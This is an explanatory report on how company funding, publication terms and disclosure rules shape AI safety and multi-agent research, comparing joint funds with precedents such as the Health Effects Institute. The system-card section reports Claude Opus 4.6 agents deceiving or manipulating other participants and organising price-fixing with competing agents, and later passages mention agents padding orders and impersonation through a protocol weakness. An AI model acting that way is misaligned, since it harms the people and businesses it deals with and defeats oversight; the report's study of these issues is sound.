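Company-funded papers are cited more often. In data from Gnewuch and Ruas, they had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for unfunded papers. This may be because companies support better-known researchers or publish software that other researchers then have to cite, as Meta did with the machine-learning library PyTorch. Company-funded papers also cited one another about two percentage points more often than other papers cited them. Gnewuch and Ruas call this insularity, but publicly funded papers and unfunded papers showed the same pattern even more strongly. Differences in subject were also small. The ten most-cited fields received 77% of the citations in company-funded papers, compared with 75% in papers with public or nonprofit funding and 72% in unfunded papers.

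These conference papers date from before companies sold capable agents, and they rely on authors to acknowledge their funders. Such acknowledgements can miss many company ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, using public records to look for recent funding, employment or joint work linking each author to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found ties recent enough for the journals to require disclosure in 49% of the papers, but readers could have learned of a tie in only 20% of the papers. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one.

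Among the people who judged the papers, about a third of the 80 academic editors and about 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names were public also had recent company ties. Assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five had no company-tied author, editor or reviewer. They also checked the editors' CVs against public records and found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If public records are as incomplete for AI researchers, the 10% that Gnewuch and Ruas found could be far too low.

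The definition of a tie is broad, however. Writing one paper with a Google employee counts, even if a later paper is about Facebook. Having a tie also doesn't mean being influenced by it. The study comes closest to measuring influence in its analysis of topics. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves work. This could be because companies prefer to study users instead of products, or because they employ or support people who were already interested in misinformation. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues say they can't tell whether the ties or the interest came first. They did not test whether researchers with ties reached different findings on the same topic.

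### A possible study of multi-agent research

Nobody appears to have studied whether funding changes findings in multi-agent research. Someone could adapt Oostrom's method to the many papers that compare models from different companies in the same environment.

The researchers would first record each paper's ties to the companies, including free model access and computing, by reading the paper and the authors' CVs and by asking the authors. They would then compare the results for the same two models across papers with different sponsors. If model A beats model B by an average of 8 points in papers that A's developer supported and by 3 points in the others, the sponsorship gap is 5 points. To test how authors interpret their results, the researchers could remove the names of models and sponsors from each paper's data and have two people write their own conclusions from it. They could then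 compare these with the paper's conclusions.

A study like this would need roughly 210 independent and 210 sponsored papers to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the illustration of Cochrane's ratio for effectiveness, where 50% of independent papers and about 64% of sponsored ones favoured the sponsor. If the gap were twice as large, about 50 of each would be enough. A first study might therefore be able to detect only a large effect.

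It would have other weaknesses. Companies replace their models every few months, so few pairs would appear in many papers. Unpublished experiments, which mattered most in Oostrom's data, would be missing. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, which would help detect people who change their approach but not industrial selection, because the researchers a company selects were already doing what it wanted.

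### The case for taking company money

Defenders of company funding can point out that it adds to the total money for research. Without Google DeepMind and Google.org, the joint fund might have supported fewer projects, and public funding would not necessarily have replaced the missing money. A biased choice of topics would do little harm if the company-funded projects didn't displace any other research.

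Whether company funding increases the total amount of research depends on the supply of qualified researchers as well as money. The Cooperative AI Foundation's experience in 2024 suggests that there may be too few researchers. If so, a company grant may move a researcher from one question to another without adding to the total. Grants that bring new people into the field, such as doctoral fellowships, are more likely to add to it.

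Some research also requires a company's cooperation. Abdalla and Abdalla, who criticize company funding, concede that critical work on systems protected as trade secrets is nearly impossible unless the companies grant access. They want the law to require companies to give unaffiliated academics access. Multi-agent researchers are in a better position than people who study social media, because anyone can pay to use a released model. But outsiders could not have measured the safety gap in teams of Mythos Preview agents while only Anthropic and its partners had access to that model. Outsiders also have no general right to see how customers' agents behave in real markets.

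Defenders can also cite the unflattering findings that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have helped to publish. These findings rule out the theory that a sponsor suppresses everything it dislikes, but they are compatible with a milder bias. In Oostrom's example, two of the 14 trials that Wyeth paid for did not favour its drug, but the overall pattern still did.

### The case for keeping a distance

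Critics doubt that useful results alone justify the relationship. Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, whose research council boasted in 1986 of having spent more than $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the science was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the companies cited the universities they had supported in court as evidence that they acted responsibly. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that the analogy is imperfect, since most people think technology companies have done more good than harm and the effects of AI are harder to measure than deaths from smoking. They still prefer cutting or severely limiting financial relationships to merely disclosing them.

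In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote an open letter to researchers at the leading AI companies, titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio describes playing down colleagues' warnings for years because it was painful to believe that a life's work could do harm, and calls this motivated reasoning. This can happen without any threat from an employer or funder, and the person affected may sincerely feel independent. Bengio also argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

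Bengio concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. But there are now better-funded places to work outside the companies. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025 to build safe AI. That is at least 20 times the size of the joint multi-agent fund. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, so the appeal is not disinterested either.

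Some safety researchers have left AI companies. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Benton argues that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, even one whose staff have good intentions.

Scott Alexander gives the opposing view in *Against SURA* (2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that safety-minded companies should stop and safety-minded employees should quit, whatever everyone else does. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but if governments fail to agree on one, he wants the safest companies to stay ahead of their rivals and use their lead to do safety research on very advanced systems before releasing them. He argues that they would waste this lead if their best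 safety researchers had left. Vitalik Buterin replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same plan as an openly nationalistic race, because in both the supposed good guys build dangerous AI as fast as they can.

The dispute is about employees, and only part of it applies to a university team with a company grant. Such a team doesn't build the company's next model, so its members can accept Bengio's view of the race and still take the money. They remain exposed to motivated reasoning, to a degree that depends on their alternatives. A tenured professor with several funders can risk annoying one of them more easily than a research fellow who has a year of company money and hopes for a job afterwards.

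Company ties among established researchers are also a concern. In the social media study, the 10% of authors with the most company support accounted for 79% of the years of funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more papers in the leading journals almost always had a company tie. If multi-agent research is similar, the researchers best placed to refuse company money are also the most likely to have taken it. Journals and funders also ask these researchers to judge other people's work.

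## What must be published, and what can be kept back?

University teams paid by the 2026 fund normally own their results, and none of the published terms lets a funder forbid a paper. Funders differ in what they require teams to publish. Google.org requires open code and data, ARIA's basic research template requires a public report, and Schmidt Sciences has announced no publication requirement. Researchers inside AI companies have less freedom because an employer can delay or stop a paper. Outsiders who test a company's models without its funding may publish what they find, but the company can close their accounts.

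### Terms in the joint fund

Schmidt Sciences does not seek ownership of what a project produces, and rights stay with the recipient unless a grant agreement provides otherwise. The call and its FAQ do not require a team to publish, release its code or show a manuscript to a funder. A team funded by a gift could therefore build a simulated market and keep it private, though reviewers would probably have marked down a testbed that nobody else could use.

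Google.org's terms, set out for applicants in the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) document *Google Funding Conditions*, are much more specific. Within three months of creating code, recipients must release it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change it. They must release other creative work under a similarly open licence on the same schedule. They must also make data freely available, subject to privacy law, and may not file patents. Applicants could refuse these terms on the application form and remain eligible for money from Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and CAIF. Google DeepMind is not on that list, which suggests that Google's money reaches the fund through Google.org.

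These conditions give Google no right to read a paper early, delay it or own the results. They let Google put the code into its products for free, but its competitors can do the same. The vaguest condition is that projects must comply with Google's AI Principles. Google can change those principles, as it did in February 2025 when it dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

ARIA has not published its terms for the joint fund, but it could use its template, the *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2024). The table compares the template's terms with the other funders' terms and with those of a typical contract between a company and a university.

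| Source of money | Who owns the results | What the team must publish | What the funder sees first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | Normally the recipient | Nothing specified in the call | A yearly progress report |
| Google.org | The recipient, which must license them openly | Code and other work within three months of creation, plus data | Nothing specified |
| ARIA template | The recipient | A public report within 18 months of the end of funding, with exceptions | Notice of publication, 30 days ahead where practicable and at least 48 hours |
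| Typical company contract | Often the university, with an option for the company to license inventions | Usually nothing | The manuscript, commonly for 30 to 60 days, with more time to file a patent |

ARIA's deadline would let a two-year project that began in January 2027 wait until June 2030 to report. By then, companies would have replaced the models the project tested, several times over. The team could wait even longer to protect confidential information or an invention, or for another substantial reason if ARIA agreed in writing.

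The 30 days' notice gives ARIA time to discuss a patent but no veto over publication. ARIA has more power over the funding. It reviews each grant at regular intervals, quarterly in the template, and can then cut the funding or change what the team has to deliver. Either side can also end the agreement on 60 days' notice without giving a reason. A funder that disliked a project could use these powers long before the team had written a paper.

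Research contracts with companies usually let the sponsor remove its own confidential information from a manuscript but not an unwelcome finding. American universities have a legal reason to insist on this limit, besides academic freedom. If a sponsor can approve or reject publications, the project may lose the export-control exemption for fundamental research.

Schmidt Sciences also applies its *Professional Ethics & Code of Conduct Policy* to people who receive its gifts and grants. It expects honesty and rigorous debate, and it asks recipients to avoid conduct that could reasonably damage its reputation. An accurate paper about a partner's product shouldn't count as such conduct, but a cautious university lawyer might want written confirmation.

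Another joint fund, the Alignment Project, has been more open about its contracts. It pays for AI alignment research with money from several bodies, including the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT published its standard agreement and warned applicants that its partners' terms might differ. If the 2026 partners did the same, a university could check for conflicts before it applied. For example, in its template, ARIA expects recipients to protect inventions, possibly with patents, while Google.org forbids patents, so a team funded by both would need amended terms.

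### Papers that companies hold back

Company staff usually need their employer's permission to publish. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made permission harder to get, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says the new rules imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says some papers could not be published at all.

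Most of this concerned commercial secrets, which any company protects. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeated a more worrying claim, that managers had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others. They reportedly also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so protecting Google's image cannot have been the only motive. Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said its policy was to give the affected company time to fix them before publication.

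Google DeepMind's staff have published multi-agent work since then, including the Concordia contest results and *Distributional AGI Safety*. But the contest tested only the small Gemma 2 model, and *Distributional AGI Safety* contains an argument but no experiments. Neither could have shown Google's best models losing to a competitor's, so they are weak tests of the reported restriction.

The dispute at OpenAI concerned research on the economic effects of AI. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025 and wrote to colleagues that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises the original Wired report, whose sources said at least one other team member had left. The team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs,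 according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that he did not want to avoid hard subjects, but argued that OpenAI was more than a research institution and had to take responsibility for outcomes. Accounts differ on why Cunningham left. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) includes him among people who left because OpenAI moved resources from experimental research to ChatGPT.

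Saunders's *AI Politics 13* describes more detailed allegations from a New York Times report in spring 2026. Anonymous sources said that Lehane had stopped or sidelined research on AI's environmental impact, gender and urban-rural differences in ChatGPT use, its influence on career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane replied on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." OpenAI had already published figures on its users' gender in September 2025, in a paper that Cunningham co-wrote, so it may have dropped further work on that subject without hiding it altogether.

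According to the same sources, the rule at OpenAI was to say nothing about a problem until there was a solution. Such a rule would be hard to detect from outside. Most of Anthropic's published papers on multi-agent failures came with remedies, which could mean that Anthropic had a similar rule or that its researchers like to fix the problems they find. Saunders credits Anthropic with voluntarily releasing unflattering studies, including one in which junior engineers who used Claude understood their work less well. But he points out that Anthropic's internal employee survey became public only through a leak.

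### Contracts that forbid criticism

Company staff who cannot publish a finding may not be free to talk about it either. In November 2026, the Washington Post reported that many employees at Google DeepMind in London had signed contracts that barred them from disparaging the company. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) describes the ban as lifelong. Google replied that it does not use the clause against people who have left, and that new recruits already sign a revised contract. Researchers want it to change the old contracts as well.

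Dozens of employees discussed the clause in a special group, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026). It is unclear whether Google could enforce the clause. British law prevents a contract from blocking certain disclosures in the public interest, such as disclosures of a crime or a danger to health and safety. An employee who only thinks a risky product needs more study would have much less protection, and may stay silent even if Google never intends to sue.

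The clause could matter for CAIF's two trustees from Google DeepMind, because their duty of independent judgement might require them to criticise their employer's conduct in a joint project. Whether either trustee signed the clause is not public.

Google also moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs in August 2026. Critics feared the team would lose some independence and its access to the laboratory's work, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. A company's global affairs department handles its relations with governments, so its managers have more reason than a research director to worry about how a finding will look. Still, a team outside the laboratory might find it easier to object to a product the laboratory wants to release.

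### Multi-agent tests in system cards

A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe the model's abilities, risks and test results. Most tests involve one model with a user or a set of tools, but Anthropic has included some with several agents. For its Claude Opus 4 card in May 2025, it let two copies of the model talk freely. Nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness, gratitude and spiritual themes, which nobody had trained the model to discuss at such length.

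The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is more relevant to markets. In one multi-agent environment, the model was told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly, and it was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants. Andon Labs, which runs simulated vending businesses to test models, reported around the same time that Opus 4.6 had organised price-fixing with competing agents. The price-fixing is a small example of the collusion that Hammond and colleagues warned about.

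Developers choose these tests themselves, so readers can't easily compare one company's models with another's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks from a new frontier model, but it doesn't require them to test several agents together. A card also describes what the developer knew at publication. Srinivasan and colleagues reported the 59-point safety gap in teams of Mythos Preview agents in November 2026, months after selected organisations began using the model.

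### Testing a company's models without its money

Outsiders who pay to use a released model must accept the developer's terms of use, which usually forbid attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Safety researchers often have to make such attempts. A company may automatically suspend an account whose activity looks like an attack. If the purchasing team's account were suspended, one manufacturer's agent would disappear from the team's simulated market halfway through the experiment.

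Multi-agent researchers who follow the 2026 funders' suggestion to distil frontier models into cheaper ones face a further problem, because the main developers' terms generally forbid customers from using a model's output to build competing models. A university team might argue that its imitation of a purchasing agent competes with nobody. That would be harder to argue if the team had Google.org money and released its work online under a licence that lets any business use it.

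*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would not sue them for research that followed its rules on reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for that research. Independent reviewers could help decide who qualified for the technical safe harbour. Researchers need both promises, because a team that loses its account can't run its experiment even if it is safe from being sued. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

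Supporters also tried to change the law, but in October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt this kind of AI research from a ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' own terms, not the ban. Changing those terms was therefore the more promising approach.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has since provided part of what the researchers wanted. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the results. The evaluators must not misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats, and they must follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws. A company may normally delay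 publication for no more than 30 business days. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

This is a stronger promise than most researchers had in 2024, but it is voluntary and companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators. A doctoral student who buys access with a credit card might not qualify. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a standard safe-harbour promise for AI research that other companies can adopt.

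Coordinated reporting has progressed less. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for describing a flaw, company reporting programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a centre that passes each report to everyone affected. The European code has no equivalent of this centre, which would be particularly useful for multi-agent problems. If agents from three companies all pad their orders, each company could reasonably tell the purchasing team that the other two are at fault.

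### A weakness in the sponsor's protocol

Suppose the purchasing team has Google.org funding and runs the kind of stress test that the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners invited. The team finds a serious weakness in A2A, which Google still helps maintain. The weakness could let a dishonest agent place orders in another company's name.

The team should first tell A2A's maintainers through their private channel for security reports. The fund's published terms do not require the team to tell Google first. A2A now belongs to a foundation with many member companies, and if the team told only Google, Google could protect its own products while its competitors' customers remained exposed. If the maintainers did not respond, or if many products needed repair, the team could turn to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and companies handle flaws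 that affect several suppliers. The team needs to tell its contact at the fund only that it has found a weakness and is delaying publication, not how the weakness works.

No general law sets how long researchers must wait before publishing a flaw. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes after 45 days. Project Zero, a group of security researchers at Google, gives other companies 90 days to fix a flaw. If the fix arrives in time, the group usually waits another 30 days for users to install it. Google would have little reason to object if the team gave A2A the same 90 days.

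The funding terms make this schedule harder to keep:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The team writes the code that tests for the weakness |
| 1 April | It confirms the weakness and tells the maintainers |
| 31 May | Last day to give ARIA 30 days' notice, if ARIA also pays for the project |
| 1 June | Google.org's deadline for releasing the code |
| 30 June | The 90 days end and the team publishes |

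Google.org counts its three months from the day the team creates the code, so the team would have to release a working test of the weakness 29 days before the maintainers' deadline. Google would presumably agree to wait, since its own protocol is at risk, but its published conditions contain no exception for security. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, another philanthropic funder, also requires open code, but its *CZI Grant Policies EOSS 6* allows rare exceptions where sharing would be impossible or counterproductive. The purchasing team should ask for a similar clause before it signs.

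If Schmidt Sciences were the only funder, the team could follow the 90-day schedule, wait longer or publish immediately. ARIA's template would also allow the delay, and ARIA promises to keep what it learns about a project's results confidential. Under a typical company contract, the sponsor would read the manuscript for a month or two before publication. The sponsor might learn of the weakness no earlier than the other maintainers, but it would see exactly what the team planned to say and have time to prepare a response.

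Separately, the team would need the simulated agents to behave dishonestly, and the developers whose models run them might suspend its accounts unless it had arranged permission. The team might also be waiting for a decision on its second yearly instalment of funding, when an argument with a funder could cost it that money.

### When delay is worth it

The safety case for delaying publication is strongest when someone is working on a fix. If the team published on 1 April, an attacker could start placing false orders while every honest company was still using the flawed version. Many organisations that use A2A would need time to test a fix before installing it. AI agents that write software well probably make early publication more dangerous, because they shorten the time between reading about a weakness and exploiting it.

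Users cannot protect themselves from a weakness they don't know about. A manufacturer might switch to confirming large orders by telephone if it knew that agents could impersonate one another. Attackers may also find the weakness on their own, and companies tend to postpone expensive repairs when there is no deadline. Secrecy also hinders research, since other teams can't check whether the weakness is real or whether the repair works. A sponsor that wanted to avoid embarrassment would give the same public reasons for delaying publication as one that wanted to protect its users.

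A fixed deadline resolves much of this disagreement because the sponsor doesn't decide when the delay ends. The team could also announce on 1 April, without giving details, that it had found a serious weakness in A2A, and give the date of the full paper. Manufacturers could then take precautions, and the maintainers would find it harder to drop the matter. But attackers would also learn where to look, so such an announcement suits a large protocol with many parts better than a small one.

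Disclosure deadlines work less well when no single repair is possible. If the weakness came from A2A's basic design, replacing that design could take years, and keeping quiet for that long would let more companies adopt a protocol the team knew to be unsafe. The team could publish that the weakness exists and what its consequences are, but leave out the working test. Other multi-agent failures, such as padding, have no maintainer who could fix them. Padding results from the agents' incentives, so no software update would remove it, and a delay would mainly deprive buyers and suppliers of a warning.

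### Declaring who paid

Once the team publishes, readers need to know whose money it used. Most medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. On its form, the committee asks authors to list all support for the paper, with no time limit, and other relevant ties from the previous 36 months. Support includes materials and services as well as money, so free access to a model should count. Nature's journals also ask authors to declare non-financial competing interests, such as an unpaid position in an organisation with a stake in the work. An adviser to CAIF who published in one of these journals might therefore have to declare that role.

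Since 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has asked authors to disclose a paper's funding and related financial ties from the previous 36 months. Authors put this information in the acknowledgements, which they leave out of the anonymous version for reviewers. Reviewers can't favour a paper because a famous laboratory paid for it, or look more closely at a comparison of models when the sponsor developed the winning one. Many AI papers also appear online months before a conference accepts them, and some never go through a conference or journal, so no editor asks about their funding.

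Funders can fill some of this gap. ARIA's template requires recipients to credit ARIA whenever they share results, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Open Science Resources* gives grantees the exact sentence to use, including the grant number. Google.org's published conditions for the joint fund don't include this requirement. If the purchasing team thanked only "the joint fund for multi-agent safety", readers could not tell whether its money came from a British public agency or from the company whose protocol it had tested.

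Declarations also depend on authors' honesty and memory, and studies of social media research have found many undeclared ties. Editors could check some declarations against funders' grant lists, but only if the funders publish who paid for each project.

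## Which safeguards have worked in other jointly funded research?

The safeguards with the best record are keeping sponsors out of the choice of projects and publishing every result. The Health Effects Institute, which the US government and vehicle makers have funded together since 1980, does both, and it upheld a finding that was likely to cost the vehicle makers money. The tobacco industry's Council for Tobacco Research also had a board of scientists, but the cigarette companies' lawyers could arrange grants without the board's involvement. Newer AI programmes have adopted parts of the institute's design, though nobody has shown that this makes their research less biased.

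These arrangements can be compared by who sets the agenda, who picks the projects, who can stop the funding, who controls publication, and what becomes public.

### Vehicle makers and their regulator

In 1977, US law began requiring vehicle makers to test how emissions affect health. The companies were on bad terms with their regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the science on both sides was defensive. According to Greenbaum's *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to set up a joint institute instead, the Health Effects Institute. The EPA granted it $25 million for 2015–2020, according to the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). Half of the institute's core budget comes from the EPA and half from 28 companies that make or sell vehicles and engines.

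The EPA and the main industry sponsors must both accept the members of the institute's board. The board then appoints one committee to choose all the projects by competition and another to review the results, and neither appointment needs the sponsors' approval. Sponsors help set priorities in a research plan that the institute renews every five years, along with its funding. A manufacturer that disliked a study could refuse to renew its support, but it could not cancel the study.

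Researchers are free to publish in journals, but they must also give the institute a final report on every analysis they performed. The institute publishes this report with the review committee's commentary. A team that tried ten statistical models and preferred one would have to report the other nine as well. The institute takes no position on policy because its board fears that, if it did, people would dismiss later results as support for that position.

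The best-known test of these rules involved the 1993 paper *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities*. Its researchers followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After they adjusted for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one (95% confidence interval 8% to 47%). The finding strengthened the case for tighter limits on fine particles. The EPA, industry and Congress wanted someone to check the result, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so they could not simply release the data.

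The institute gave the job to an outside team with access to all the data. In *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, Krewski, Burnett and colleagues audited a sample of the original records and recalculated the results, then tried other statistical models. They found that the original team had missed 928 person-years of observation and 14 deaths, but adding these made no important difference, and they reproduced the 26% figure.

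This result was unwelcome to the companies that paid half of the institute's core budget but convenient for the EPA, which paid the other half, so it does not show that the institute could resist the agency. Another of Greenbaum's examples is better evidence that it could. The institute had nearly 90 older adults breathe ozone, and the researchers found no convincing effect on the heart or blood vessels, which gave the EPA no new argument for stricter limits. Greenbaum was the institute's president and chose favourable examples, but the two results did not favour the same funder.

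This work was slow. The reanalysis came out in July 2000, more than six years after the original study. In 1986, six years after its launch, the institute had completed four of 49 projects, which had an estimated total cost of $15 million, according to *Air Quality Standards*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. A multi-agent study that took six years would describe models that were no longer in use.

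### The tobacco council's two routes to a grant

American cigarette companies set up a joint research body in 1954 that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. It closed under the companies' 1998 settlement with US states, according to Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence*.

The tobacco industry's research council had a scientific advisory board that funded basic research. The University of Minnesota did millions of dollars' worth of studies for the council. But critics described a separate, informal board on which industry lawyers chose "special projects", according to Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco funds school research*. Leaked letters support the critics' account. In dozens of the letters, lawyers at two outside firms asked the cigarette companies' top lawyers to approve grants for particular researchers, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. Some of the money went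 to people looking for explanations of heart disease besides smoking. In a 1974 memo, the research director of the cigarette maker Lorillard wrote that the industry had chosen joint research for purposes such as "public relations, political relations, position for litigation".

The Department of Justice (2003) later described the same sequence in its case against the companies, with lawyers recommending projects and the companies approving them. A federal judge ruled largely in the department's favour in 2006.

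A biologist with a grant from the scientific board could honestly say that scientists had chosen the project. The board's role made the council look respectable but did not stop the lawyers. An independent panel is therefore a weak safeguard unless it must approve all of a fund's spending. Outsiders also learned how the special projects worked only decades later. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, relied partly on company documents from an anonymous source.

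The two bodies' rules don't explain the whole difference between them. The cigarette companies had no regulator paying half the cost, and they had far more to lose from honest findings than vehicle makers did. The comparison is good evidence that the institute's rules work as a package, but much weaker evidence that any one of them works on its own.

### Amazon's money and NSF's reviewers

The clearest attempt to keep a company at a distance from the AI research it funded was a US programme on fairness in AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a public funder, and Amazon planned to give about $10 million each over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). The first call offered six to nine awards of $750,000 to $1.25 million. By the final call, NSF had lowered the range to $600,000 to $1 million (NSF,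 2021), and Amazon Science reported that NSF chose thirteen projects.

The rules of the first call (NSF 2019) barred Amazon from taking part in the review, observing it or receiving any proposals. NSF told the company only how many proposals had been submitted, how many institutions had applied and how many proposals fell into each rating category. After choosing the winners, NSF gave Amazon their names, contact details and budgets so that the company could pay its part under a separate agreement.

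NSF let Amazon's engineers advise a project if its researchers asked or agreed, because the engineers might know things that a university team did not. The researchers did not have to follow the advice or use Amazon's products, and they were not supposed to tell Amazon anything they did not intend to share widely.

AIwire (2019) wrote that Amazon clearly had a stake in how people defined fairness in AI, and that barring it from choosing projects had done little to reassure sceptics who feared the influence of large technology companies. NSF replied that it alone selected the winners, through its standard review process. This is a good answer to the charge that Amazon would pick friendly researchers, but it doesn't address the worry about Amazon's influence on the research agenda, because NSF and Amazon issued the call together. They required "computational innovation" and expected a computer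 scientist to lead each project. A sociologist who wanted to study whether a company should automate a decision at all would have had trouble qualifying, though NSF might well have set the same conditions without Amazon.

Amazon also kept some influence after the selection. It could require reports, calls and site visits, and it managed its share of each award as it saw fit. Researchers had to promise to publish all results promptly, but they could delay releasing data and software long enough to apply for a patent, and NSF and Amazon would get a free licence to the invention. They also had to release their code under a licence that lets companies build it into closed products. The usual alternative, a "copyleft" licence, would have required anyone who distributed a modified version to share their changes.

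NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains that the published award budgets include only NSF's portion, so they do not show how much Amazon gave to any project.

### Who runs the AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund's first administrator was an outside organization, the Meridian Institute. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the fund as "administered independently" by Meridian. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, which is the AI companies' own organization, took over running the fund.

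Nothing suggests that the Frontier Model Forum has since favoured its members, but it would be hard to tell, because its page on the fund contains no rules on who selects projects or when a company must stay out of a decision. In its launch announcement, copied on the site Granted AI, Meridian promised an advisory board with a range of perspectives to guide the fund's strategy, but the Forum's page does not mention one.

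The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research. Company experts may well be the best judges of what is urgent, and a small fund can act faster without a long public process. Still, the fund lost its main structural safeguard because one contractor shut down. A fund that wants to stay independent needs a rule for replacing its administrator.

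### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its funding had reached £27 million by early 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and two partners in the 2026 multi-agent fund, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA.

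More than 800 teams applied to UK AISI's funding call, 101 were shortlisted and 60 won funding. Under the process described in *How to apply* (2025), each shortlisted team spent about four weeks improving its proposal with a "research sponsor" from the institute. Those sponsors did not sit on the panel that judged the full proposals, so nobody assessed a proposal they had helped to write. But each funder could also score proposals by its own criteria and set its own contract terms, which gives companies more discretion than NSF gave Amazon.

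OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of already vetted projects that can receive money. This is easier to believe because OpenAI joined after experts had reviewed the proposals, too late to shape the call or discourage anyone from applying. It could still choose which of the vetted projects to pay for, and UK AISI's announcement does not list which funder paid for which project.

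UK AISI is unusually frank about its agenda. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, it explains that some topics have more detail than others mostly because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them, and it invites proposals on anything else relevant. UK AISI also names the outside experts who guide the project, including Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero was among the 60 winners, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Neither tie shows that anyone acted improperly, and a project that avoided every such tie would have few experts left. But UK AISI did not say in its announcement whether Bengio had stayed out of the decision on LawZero.

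Government funding also has conditions. Under the standard agreement from DSIT, the department that houses UK AISI, teams are reimbursed monthly for what they have spent. The department can change the funded work with reasonable notice, and either side can end the grant with 30 working days' notice. A team could also lose its grant by taking money from another body whose activities are likely to bring the department into disrepute. The researchers own their results, but the department can reuse them.

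A more basic criticism is that the sums are too small. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, questions whether spending on safety can keep up with the industry's growth. Continuity is also a problem. UK AISI first expected to open another round in summer 2026, but by August it said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year. The Health Effects Institute's sponsors, by contrast, commit for five years at a time.

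### How the 2026 fund compares

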